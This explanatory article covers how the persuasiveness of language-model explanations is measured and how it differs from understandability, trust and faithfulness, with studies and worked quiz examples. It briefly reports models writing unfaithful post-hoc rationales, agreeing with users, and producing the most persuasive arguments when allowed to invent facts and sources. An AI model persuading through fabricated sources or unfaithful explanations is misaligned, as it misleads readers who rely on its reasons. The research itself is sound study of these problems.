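# Persuasiveness of language-model explanations: how it is measured and whether it tracks understandability or trust

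## What a language model's explanation is and what it can do to a reader

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons along with their answers. The persuasiveness of those reasons is how far they move a reader's belief or choice towards the position they support. It matters because readers who don't already know the answer often have little else to judge it by. An explanation can persuade readers whether or not they understand it, and neither persuasion nor understanding shows that the answer is right.

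Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Rome or New York is farther north. The chatbot answers New York, explaining that New York has much colder winters than Rome and that places generally get colder with distance from the equator. Both statements are true, but the answer is wrong. Rome lies at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7.

If the reader thought the two cities equally likely before reading the explanation and afterwards puts the chance of New York at 85 percent, the explanation was persuasive and raised her estimate by 35 percentage points. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing she says the text was, which need not match that change. In the loose sense of understandability, she understands the explanation if she can restate its argument about winters. In the strict sense, she has to understand how the model behaves. One test of this is simulatability, which is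 whether she can use the explanation to predict what the model will answer about Paris and Montreal. The winter argument would lead her to predict Montreal, so if the model answers Paris, she has understood the text but not how the model behaves.

Trust is her willingness to accept the model's answer. Trustworthiness is whether the model or the explanation deserves to be trusted. Reliance is what she does, here writing "New York" on the sheet, regardless of how much trust she would report on a questionnaire. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which here means writing "Rome". A single question cannot show how well she does this. Over fifty questions, a researcher can separate her discrimination (how well she tells the model's right answers from its wrong ones) from her response bias (her general readiness to say that the model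 is right). A reader who accepts all fifty answers accepts every correct one but shows no discrimination, because she accepts any wrong ones too.

### The kinds of explanation readers meet

If the model first answers "New York" and then writes the paragraph about winters to justify it, the paragraph is a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, and it is often long and full of false starts. Most people never see a trace, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead.

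Because a trace precedes the answer, it looks like a record of how the model got there. Palod and colleagues warn against reading it that way, and one of their results shows how poorly readers judge whether a text explains how a model reached its answer. They gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems with a model's answers, and asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 percent of the post-hoc explanations, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the full traces. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, worked from the finished answers to write the post-hoc explanations, which readers most often said helped. Each group had only 25 people, so the percentages are imprecise.

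A fourth kind is the prose account of a statistical model's prediction. A model might predict from a table of facts whether a student will pass a course. A technique such as SHAP then gives each fact a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and a language model turns the numbers into a paragraph. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe two systems that do this, Explingo and XAIStories. Explingo uses one language model to write the account and another to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. With XAIStories, general users found the story more convincing than the bare SHAP output in 93 percent of cases. They also understood the statistical model's reasoning better, but their agreement with its decisions did not change. Accounts of this kind are useful to researchers because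 anyone can check the prose against the numbers, which don't exist when a language model explains its own answer.

Some experiments use a placebic explanation as a control. It has the form of an explanation but no useful content ("New York, because that is the city further north"). A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against the model's answer. In this example, it would add that the Mediterranean keeps Rome's winters mild, so cold is a poor guide to latitude. Researchers can also have a persuader argue for Rome with some readers and for New York with others. The truth advantage is how much more the persuader moves readers when arguing for the true claim than when arguing for the false one.

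### One property without the others

Small changes to the quiz example pull persuasiveness, understandability, trust and trustworthiness apart.

An explanation can be persuasive without being understandable or trustworthy, and without winning the reader's trust. If a model is asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, it might defend New York with a dense paragraph on isotherms and continental air masses. The reader cannot restate any of it, but it sounds learned, and her confidence in New York rises from 50 to 65 percent. She still wants to check a map before writing down an answer. If the model instead chooses New York "because N comes before R in the alphabet", she understands the explanation perfectly, but it does not persuade her. A reader can also trust a model without using its explanation, as when someone whose chatbot has served him well for a year writes down "New York" and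 never reads the reasons. Finally, if the model answers Rome and supports it with "φ = 41.9° against 40.7°", the explanation is correct and deserves acceptance, but it does not help a reader who doesn't know that φ stands for latitude and is sure that the colder city must be farther north.

Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it has to be deliberate. Marusich and colleagues follow a common convention that persuasion is intentional communication that aims to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines it by its effect, as "any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication". The second definition suits language models better because a researcher can measure how much readers' attitudes changed without first settling whether a model intends anything.

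### Where the distinction comes from

People who built advice-giving software ran into all this long before chatbots. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, trace it to early medical expert systems, for which Buchanan and Shortliffe already listed acceptance and persuasion among the possible goals of an explanation, next to debugging and education. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or books or cameras, then produced the list that most later work uses. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give seven aims:

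| Aim | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Explaining how the system works |
| Scrutability | Letting users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Raising users' confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Helping users make good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Convincing users to try or buy |
| Efficiency | Helping users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Making the system easier or more enjoyable to use |

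In this list, trust means more confidence in the system, whether or not the system deserves it. The list has no separate entry for understandability, and the closest is transparency.

The aims of an explanation can conflict, so Tintarev and Masthoff want evaluators to state which one they are testing. "It is a funny comedy" may be effective because it helps a viewer choose well, but it isn't transparent if the system picked the film because people with similar ratings liked it. Transparency can lower trust if users see how the system works and think it works badly. A persuasive explanation may also hide the information that would have led the viewer to skip the film.

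Bilgic and Mooney made this last conflict measurable in 2005 for a book recommender. They contrasted explanations that promote an item with those that help users judge whether they will like it. In their procedure, the user rates a book from the explanation alone, tries the book (or a close substitute for reading it), and then rates it again. The explanation promoted the book if the first rating is far above the second, and informed the user if the two agree. Bilgic and Mooney held that informing users matters more in the long run because it helps to build trust and attract users.

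Gedikli and colleagues later ran a similar procedure on films, with ten styles of explanation and 105 participants, in a study that Jannach and colleagues summarise. Participants overestimated films most when the explanation only stated how many other users had rated the film four or higher. With clouds of keywords about the film's content, the two ratings were almost equal, though participants needed more time. This measure makes persuasiveness and effectiveness opposites by definition, because only a gap between the two ratings counts as persuasion. If persuasion is instead any movement towards the position argued for, a text that moves the quiz reader from New York to Rome is both persuasive and helpful.

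Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) apply the distinction to language models in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*. They define an explanation as misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. An explanation can be inaccurate because it gets a fact wrong, as when a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* and falsely says that both films take place in Paris. It can also misstate the reason for the recommendation, as when the system cites the film's resemblance to the James Bond films but the algorithm chose it because other Bond fans had liked it. This second explanation may be true of the film and still give the viewer a wrong idea of the system.

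### Plausibility and faithfulness

That second failing is a failure of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the model's answer, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to people. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with formalising the two as independent properties. The argument about winters is plausible to most people, though perhaps not to a geographer. Its faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model, and the reader sees the same words whether it is faithful or not. If a link between New York and cold weather produced the answer, the explanation is faithful even though the answer is wrong. If the answer came from something else, such as New York turning up more often near the word "north" in the training text, the argument about winters was added afterwards and is unfaithful.

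Researchers use the term "persuasiveness" inconsistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives persuasiveness as another name for plausibility, then describes plausibility as persuasiveness and understandability together. This conflates three different properties. Someone who was already certain of New York will find the winter argument plausible and easy to follow, but it will not change her belief.

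Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, sum up the current debate by calling models' explanations of their own answers "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They give three reasons to doubt the explanations' faithfulness. First, a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. Second, asking for an explanation can change the answer, so there may be no separate decision to explain. Third, models tend to agree with users and to invent facts, and either tendency can produce coherent reasons for an answer that had other causes.

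The usual tests of faithfulness also have problems. A typical test removes the words given as decisive in the explanation and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that the same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next, and that deleting a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. A model may also still label a review as positive or negative after every word that expresses a feeling has been removed, though they concede that this last result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The test therefore seems better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

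Other recent evidence on the faithfulness of models' self-explanations is mixed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that these explanations help predict models' behaviour, so they seem to carry some information about the model. But *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models' statements about their own state changed with the framing of the prompt even though the state itself did not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

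Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions. A doctor, for instance, would get the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, treat it as argument, and decide. The researchers also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they have just argued that existing tests cannot establish faithfulness. Whether a reader needs a faithful explanation probably depends on what she is trying to judge. The quiz reader can judge this one answer without knowing how the model came by its argument, but she needs to notice that cold is a poor guide to latitude. She does need a faithful explanation to judge what the model will do with the next question.

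### Two routes of persuasion

Whether she notices depends on how she reads. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish a central route, on which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they follow a simple cue such as an expert source, a confident tone or sheer length. People take the central route when they are motivated and able to think the matter through. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students a recorded case for a compulsory final exam. When the exam was to start the next year, the students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. When it was ten years away, they responded mainly to whether the case came from a commission under a Princeton professor or from a high-school class. Every recording contained eight arguments, to keep length from acting as a cue. Language models can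 produce extra text so easily that length can readily become a cue in their explanations. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which people who judged by rule of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations from a model raised readers' confidence in its answers. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), however, where explanations ran to a few dozen words, differences in length did not predict which option people chose. A better layout of the arguments does not put every reader on the central route either. In the verbal reasoning tasks of *Graphionale* (2026), diagrams of a model's argument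 reduced excessive trust only among participants inclined to effortful thinking.

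## How to measure persuasiveness

Many studies measure the persuasiveness of an explanation by asking readers how convincing it was. Stronger measures record readers' beliefs or choices, ideally comparing a group that saw the explanation with one that didn't. The measures below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The last two, switching and weight on advice, are the closest to a real decision, but they need a control group just as belief scores do.

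### Ratings of convincingness

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, used a typical questionnaire of eight pairs of opposites, each rated on a seven-point scale. Four pairs concern the message's effect, such as convincing or not convincing, and four concern its qualities, such as logical or illogical. The researchers averaged the eight ratings and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. This statistic approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Such a high alpha means the items measure something in common, but this need not be the power to change minds, and half of the items concern something closer to plausibility. The average score was 6 out of 7, which leaves little room for a better message to score higher.

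A persuasiveness rating can also be unclear about who is being persuaded. The quiz reader from the previous section might call the winter argument convincing because it convinced her, or because she expects it to convince other people. According to *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), most people had more than one person or group in mind when they rated a message, and the more they had in mind, the higher they rated it. Asking "how convincing was this to you?" at least removes that ambiguity.

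### Pairwise comparison

People use rating scales differently, so one reader's 5 may be another's 6. Asking which of two explanations is more convincing avoids this. The Bradley-Terry model then turns many such choices into one score per explanation. It gives each explanation *i* a positive strength *s*, and the probability that a reader prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

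Suppose 75 of 100 readers prefer explanation A to B, and 60 of another 100 prefer B to C. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 4.5, so the model predicts that A will beat C with probability 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or about 82 percent. If a third group instead splits evenly between A and C, no single ranking describes what readers find convincing. With more explanations, software estimates the strengths that make all the observed choices most probable.

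The strengths are only relative. Multiplying all three by ten changes none of the predictions, so the scores cannot show whether the explanations changed readers' beliefs. A could score highest even if none of the three explanations did.

A forced choice produces a winner even when the texts hardly differ. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2026) used a four-way choice to choose the language model that would write the arguments for its main experiment. For each of 40 question-and-answer pairs, four people read arguments by four models and picked the best and most believable one. OpenAI's GPT-4o got the most votes, although the judges found it hard to choose because the texts were so similar.

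### Belief before and after reading

A more elaborate method is to ask people for their belief before and after they read the explanation. Persuasiveness is then the final belief minus the initial one. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an early and influential study of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. It covered 28 policy topics on which few people have settled views, such as rules for AI companions, with a claim on each side, 56 in all. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average of their shifts. The study had 3,832 participants, some of whom wrote the human arguments and competed for a bonus.

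Within both the small and the large models, all now long out of date, each generation scored higher on persuasiveness than the one before. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, did not differ significantly from the human ones. Of the four prompts used, the one that let the model make up facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Most participants either kept the same rating or raised it by one point.

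A before-and-after score can go wrong in several ways. In an invented example, readers rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that New York lies farther north than Rome. Their average rating is 40 before they read the model's explanation and 52 afterwards, a change of 12 points.

Some of those points may come from demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly. Someone who answers the same question before and after reading an argument can easily guess that the researcher expects her answer to change. Anthropic warned that some participants may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable or to follow instructions. It also described an opposite effect, anchoring, in which people stay close to the number they have just given.

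Regression to the mean is a statistical effect that needs no guesswork by the participant. Answers are partly random, so people who give an extreme answer first tend to give a less extreme one next time. Suppose the average answer is 50, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.8 when they read nothing in between. Readers who first said 20 will then say, on average, 50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26. A researcher who recruits only these sceptics will therefore record six points of apparent persuasion even if they read nothing.

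Ceiling and floor effects can hide how persuasive an explanation is. A reader whose belief in an answer starts at 97 percent can rise by at most three points, however good the explanation is, and a reader who already thinks an answer impossible cannot lower her belief in it any further. Choosing questions on which beliefs start near the middle helps, as does reporting results separately by starting belief. Some researchers convert beliefs to log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), which stretches the ends of the scale. On that scale, a rise from 95 to 98 percent is a larger change than a rise from 50 to 60 percent (0.95 against 0.41). The conversion fails for readers who answer exactly 0 or 100 percent, and online surveys always have some.

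### The same change against a control group

The remedy for much of this is a second group, assigned at random, that answers both questions without seeing the explanation. Say that its average belief goes from 40 to 43 (again an invented number). The effect of the explanation is the difference between the two changes:

(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12 − 3 = 9 points

The three points subtracted would have appeared anyway, through regression to the mean, second thoughts or being asked twice. If the control readers saw the model's answer without its reasons, the subtraction also removes the effect of the answer, and the remaining nine points are the effect of the reasons alone. If they saw neither, the nine points combine both effects. A control group does not raise the ceiling. It also leaves some of the demand effect in place unless the control readers get something to read too, because readers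 who have seen no argument have less reason to think they are expected to change their minds.

Anthropic used a different, weaker control, in which participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their average shift in opinion was close to zero, which is some evidence that they weren't answering carelessly or at random. But someone who is sure that water freezes at 0°C has no vague opinion that might drift and little temptation to give the answer the researcher seems to want, so the result is little evidence of how far opinions on AI companions would have moved without an argument. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, since any such drift should affect every model's score about equally.

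With random assignment, a researcher can also skip the first question and compare only final beliefs, 52 against 43. This avoids anchoring and gives participants fewer hints about the study's purpose, but the estimate is less precise when first and second answers are strongly correlated. Suppose each group has 100 readers, beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.8. Comparing changes then gives an effect of 9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 13.4. Comparing final beliefs widens the interval to about 2 to 16. If the correlation is below 0.5, comparing changes is the less precise method, because subtracting the first answer adds more noise than it removes.

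The average change also doesn't show how much individual readers moved. An average of nine points may mean that every reader moved by nine, or that one in five moved by 45 and the rest didn't move. Comparing a histogram of individual changes with the control group's usually shows which happened.

### Arguments for and against everyday answers

Palta and colleagues measured persuasion with separate groups of readers, whom they did not question beforehand. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense tests, 50 from Social IQa (how people feel and act) and 50 from CommonsenseQA (general knowledge of everyday life). For each question they kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, which made 200 question-and-answer pairs. They had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer, each at most two sentences long, and told it to defend the assigned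 side regardless of merit. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom", the correct answer, is that it is private and quiet, and the argument against is that people in many households share their bedrooms.

Participants rated how plausible the answer was on a scale of 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) and 5 (very likely). Because they rated the answer rather than the argument, a change in the rating shows a change in belief. Five people rated each answer alongside the argument for it, five alongside the argument against it, and five alongside both, giving 3,000 ratings. The baseline came from 1,000 ratings without arguments that the lead author and others had collected for an earlier paper.

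| Answers rated | Average with no argument | Shift with argument for | Shift with argument against | Shift with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, correct | 4.11 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social IQa, wrong | 2.34 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer had the larger effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point on a scale that spans four points. In one case, people rated whether Riley, who has covered up with a blanket, first had to fetch it from the closet. The argument against this answer was that Riley already seemed to have the blanket, and the average rating fell by 3.2 points.

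Supporting arguments shifted the average plausibility rating across all answers by only +0.10 on Social IQa and not at all on CommonsenseQA. As the table shows, they made wrong answers more plausible and correct answers less so, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Correct answers started above 4, so a ceiling can explain why their ratings didn't rise, but not why they fell. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers expect people to say no more than they need to, so an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible" implies that it is only plausible. For example, when the question was where a teacher was playing the piano to students, the rating for "music room" fell by a full point after an argument in its favour. Models rating the same items did not show this effect, and on average rated correct answers higher after a supporting argument.

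Part of each shift in the table could come from differences between raters. The baseline ratings came from different people in an earlier study, and if the later raters simply used the middle of the scale more, ratings would fall for correct answers and rise for wrong ones even if the arguments had no effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because opposing arguments lowered the ratings of wrong answers, which were already low. It is safer to compare ratings given with a supporting argument to ratings given with an opposing one, since both come from the new study. For Social IQa, the gap is 1.12 points for correct answers and 0.96 for wrong ones. For CommonsenseQA, it is 0.63 and 0.90. So changing the side GPT-4o argued for moved people's judgments of everyday situations by about 0.6 to 1.1 points out of a possible four.

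Adding arguments significantly changed the distribution of ratings in every case except supporting arguments on Social IQa (p = 0.069). The counts of individual answers are harder to interpret. With an opposing argument, 69 percent of Social IQa answers were rated less plausible and 2 percent more plausible. On CommonsenseQA, the paper reports that 33 percent were rated less plausible, 9 percent more plausible and 58 percent the same. If 58 percent really did not change, the answers that fell would need an average drop of at least 2.3 points to produce the overall shift of −0.76. The count probably treats small changes as no change.

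Palta and colleagues also examined what predicts the size of a shift. Argument length hardly mattered, though it could not vary much because arguments were limited to two sentences. The initial rating mattered more, with each extra point associated with a shift about half a point lower. They interpret this as anchoring, where answers with high initial ratings move less. This interpretation is doubtful because regression to the mean produces the same negative relationship. An answer that five people happened to overrate the first time will tend to get a lower rating from the next five. Also, under opposing arguments, the answers with the highest initial ratings moved the most.

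All of the raters were English-speaking Americans with university degrees, and a single model, GPT-4o, wrote all of the arguments. The experiment shows that short arguments from a language model can shift judgments that people can make without expert help. It did not test how far a model's explanation of its own answer would shift them, because the researchers assigned GPT-4o the side to argue.

### Switching to the model's answer

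A reader's belief can change without changing her answer. If her confidence in New York rises from 20 to 40 percent, she still chooses the other option, Rome. When readers have to choose an answer, researchers often measure agreement, the share of readers' answers that match the model's. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used this measure on factual questions with two possible answers. Agreement is a flawed measure of persuasion because it includes readers who would have given the same answer anyway. On a two-option question, a reader who ignores the model and flips a coin agrees with it half of the time.

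To measure the switching rate, researchers have each reader answer a question alone, see the model's answer and explanation, and answer again. The rate is how often readers adopt the model's answer, counting only the cases where they first disagreed with it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with suggestions from an AI system that was right in about 73 percent of cases. Participants switched 42.9 percent of the time when the suggestion contradicted their first choice, but only 0.68 percent of the time when it matched. People therefore seldom changed their answers at random, and the switches were almost certainly a response to the system.

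Some participants saw the suggestion alone, and others also saw one of three explanations containing the same information: coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart, or a text. The text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the chart by 4.9, while the highlights had no clear effect. An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities, so the text did not make participants 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, as Spillner and colleagues put it. If 30 percent of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying their odds by 6.5 raises that to about 74 percent, which is two and a half times as many. The estimate of 6.5 is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22, and it applies to people who had no experience with AI. For those who had some, the odds ratio for text was closer to 1.8.

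People may switch their answer without weighing the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation to check whether people were reading, and 87 percent of those shown that explanation missed the instruction. Skipping was easy on that task because everyone's first choice was correct and the system agreed with it. When the system disagreed, people took about twice as long over their final choice. Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in almost 45 percent of all cases, so part of an explanation's effect may come from its presence rather than its content.

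Asking people for a first choice may make them harder to persuade. In the same study, participants who took longer to make their first choice were less likely to change it, which the researchers attribute to people's attachment to choices they have thought through. A two-step experiment might therefore record less switching than the same explanation would cause in ordinary use, where people often read the model's answer before forming their own.

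Switching rates from different studies are hard to compare because the denominators differ. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to label news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label. Participants changed 19.89 percent of their decisions when the label came with a detailed explanation of about 82 words, and 7.53 percent when it came with a brief one of about 27 words. These are shares of all decisions, including those where the person and the model agreed from the start, so they look much smaller than the 42.9 percent in the student task. No group saw a label without an explanation, so the study cannot show how much a brief explanation adds to a bare label. The difference between the two formats may also partly reflect confidence, because the group with brief explanations was more confident to begin with,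 and confident people may be slower to change their minds.

### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, a researcher can measure how far the reader moves towards it. The usual formula is

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the reader estimates Rome's latitude at 50 degrees north, the model's answer is 42, and she revises her estimate to 46. Her weight on the advice is (46 − 50) / (42 − 50) = 0.5, which means she moved half of the way to the model's answer. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model, and 1 means that she adopted its number. The weight captures partial movement, which a switching rate does not. Because it is a fraction of the distance, it can be compared across questions about latitudes, prices and calories.

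*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates the weight a reader gives to advice to how reliable she thinks it is. If she averages her own estimate and the model's in proportion to their perceived precision, and considers the model's *r* times as precise as hers, the weight equals *r* / (1 + *r*). A weight of 0.5 therefore means that she considers the two equally precise, and a weight of one third means that she considers the model's half as precise as her own. This interpretation does not apply to weights below 0, where people move away from the advice, or above 1, where they overshoot it.

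The formula fails when the first estimate is already close to the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which used the measure to study AI advice in pathology, notes that it is undefined when the two are equal, because the denominator is zero. Cases where they are almost equal cause more trouble because they stay in the data. If the reader starts at 42.5 degrees, reads 42 and ends at 43.5, a change of one degree gives a weight of −2, and a few such cases can badly distort an average. Researchers commonly cap extreme values or exclude these cases, and they should report how many cases they changed or excluded. They can also use a regression to predict the final estimate from the initial estimate and the advice. This avoids the division, but it becomes unreliable when initial estimates and advice are strongly correlated, as they will be if people and the model are both nearly right.

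An average weight can also hide how individual readers responded. If half of them ignore the model and half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway to its answer. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments, using a statistical model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some experiments people declined advice more often than they compromised, and they rarely adopted it in full. An explanation that leads people to compromise when they would have declined the advice has a different effect from one that leads them to adopt it when they would have compromised.

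People give considerable weight to advice that comes without reasons. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, from experiments in which the advice is typically a bare number. Participants moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. If people who read a model's explanation move 45 percent of the way towards its estimate, much of that movement may not be due to the explanation. The explanation's persuasiveness is the difference between that figure and how far similar readers move when they see the same estimate without reasons.

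### Whether ratings predict actual change

Asking for ratings takes far less effort than measuring change against a control group, and research on language models often treats the two as if they gave the same results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies had measured persuasion variously as attitude change, intention, compliance, support for a policy and perceived effectiveness. It warns that perceived effectiveness may overstate persuasion, because people give the answer that seems desirable or are only imagining the situation. For each study, it therefore used the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour.

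In a 2018 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested whether messages that people rate as more persuasive actually persuade more. The meta-analysis covered 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message with the higher rating was also more effective in 58 percent of cases, which did not differ significantly from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rankings by rating and by effect was −0.05.

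An earlier meta-analysis seemed to show the opposite. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude over 40 cases, and concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages. This result and O'Keefe's can both be correct, because the 0.41 correlation describes people, while O'Keefe's figures describe messages. People who rate a message as more convincing also tend to hold attitudes closer to it. In a small invented example of the difference, six readers rate an explanation from 1 to 7, and a researcher records how many points each reader's belief moved.

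| Explanation | Ratings by its three readers | Points each reader moved | Average rating | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 6, 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 6, 10, 14 | 4 | 10 |

For each explanation, the readers who gave higher ratings also shifted their views more, and the correlation between rating and shift across all six readers is 0.66. But B shifted readers' views more than A did despite its lower average rating, so a researcher who chose between them by rating would pick the less persuasive one.

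One likely reason for the pattern is that a rating depends on the reader as much as on the text. A smoker who already plans to quit will probably call an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and is also more likely to quit, even if the advertisement has no effect. Similarly, someone who half believes that cold cities lie farther north will find the winter argument convincing and will be easier to sway toward answering New York.

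There is evidence that finding a message convincing helps to change a person's mind. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed responses to messages that appeal to fear, and its statistical models fitted better when perceived effectiveness led to actual effectiveness than when the order was reversed. Two of its datasets, with about 200 people each, recorded everything at a single point in time, so they are weak evidence about cause and effect. Even if the causal claim is right, the message with the highest average rating may not change the most minds.

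Much of this research concerns health campaigns, which differ from a model's explanation of a quiz answer, but the little direct evidence on explanations is consistent with its findings. Users of XAIStories found its prose more convincing than the numbers alone but did not agree with the statistical model more often.

Researchers who want to choose between two explanations but cannot observe real decisions can measure how far each one changes readers' stated beliefs, which is better than relying on ratings. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome was attitude, intention or behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to expect the explanations to rank in roughly the same order by their effect on behaviour as by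 their effect on beliefs.

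## How to measure understandability, and whether persuasive explanations are better understood

An explanation can persuade a reader who hasn't understood it, so understanding has to be tested separately from persuasion. The tests need to cover both whether the reader understands the text and whether she understands how the model behaves. People who call an explanation convincing usually also say they understand it, but the connection is weaker when their understanding is tested. Convincing explanations can help people grasp the reasons a model gives, but there is only weak evidence that they help people predict a language model's next answer.

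### Whether readers understand the text

The simplest way to measure understandability is to ask people whether they understood the explanation. For a data set called CounterEval, Domnich, Välja and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), had people rate from 1 to 6 how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well". Such a rating records whether people feel they understood, so a quiz reader who misreads the winter argument as a claim about summers can still sincerely give it a 6.

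Comprehension questions can catch a reader's misunderstanding if people have to read the explanation to answer them. "Which city has colder winters?" is a poor question because many people already know the answer. A better one is "In this argument, what are New York's cold winters supposed to show?" Researchers can check their questions by giving them to people who have not seen the explanation.

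A readability formula needs no readers at all. The best known is the reading-ease score that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Plain English scores about 60 to 70, and very difficult academic prose scores below 30. The sentence "New York has much colder winters than Rome" has 8 words and 10 syllables, so its score is

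206.835 − 1.015 × 8 − 84.6 × (10 / 8) = 206.835 − 8.12 − 105.75 ≈ 93

"Continental air masses depress New York's winter isotherms" also has 8 words but 16 syllables, and its score is about 29.5.

The formula uses only the lengths of words and sentences. "Rome has much colder winters than New York" is false and also scores 93, as does the same sentence with its words in random order. Readability scores are therefore poor evidence that anyone understood a text, but they are useful for checking that two versions are about equally hard to read. Marusich and colleagues ran this check on the neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations that GPT-4o wrote for their experiment. Average length and reading level were similar across the three styles, so a model can write more persuasively without writing more simply.

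### Whether readers can predict the model's answer

Understanding the model is harder to test. Researchers can ask people how predictable they find a system, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire scale for this. But its review of earlier work warns that explanations can affect people's perceptions and their performance in opposite ways. A direct test is to have people predict what the system will do.

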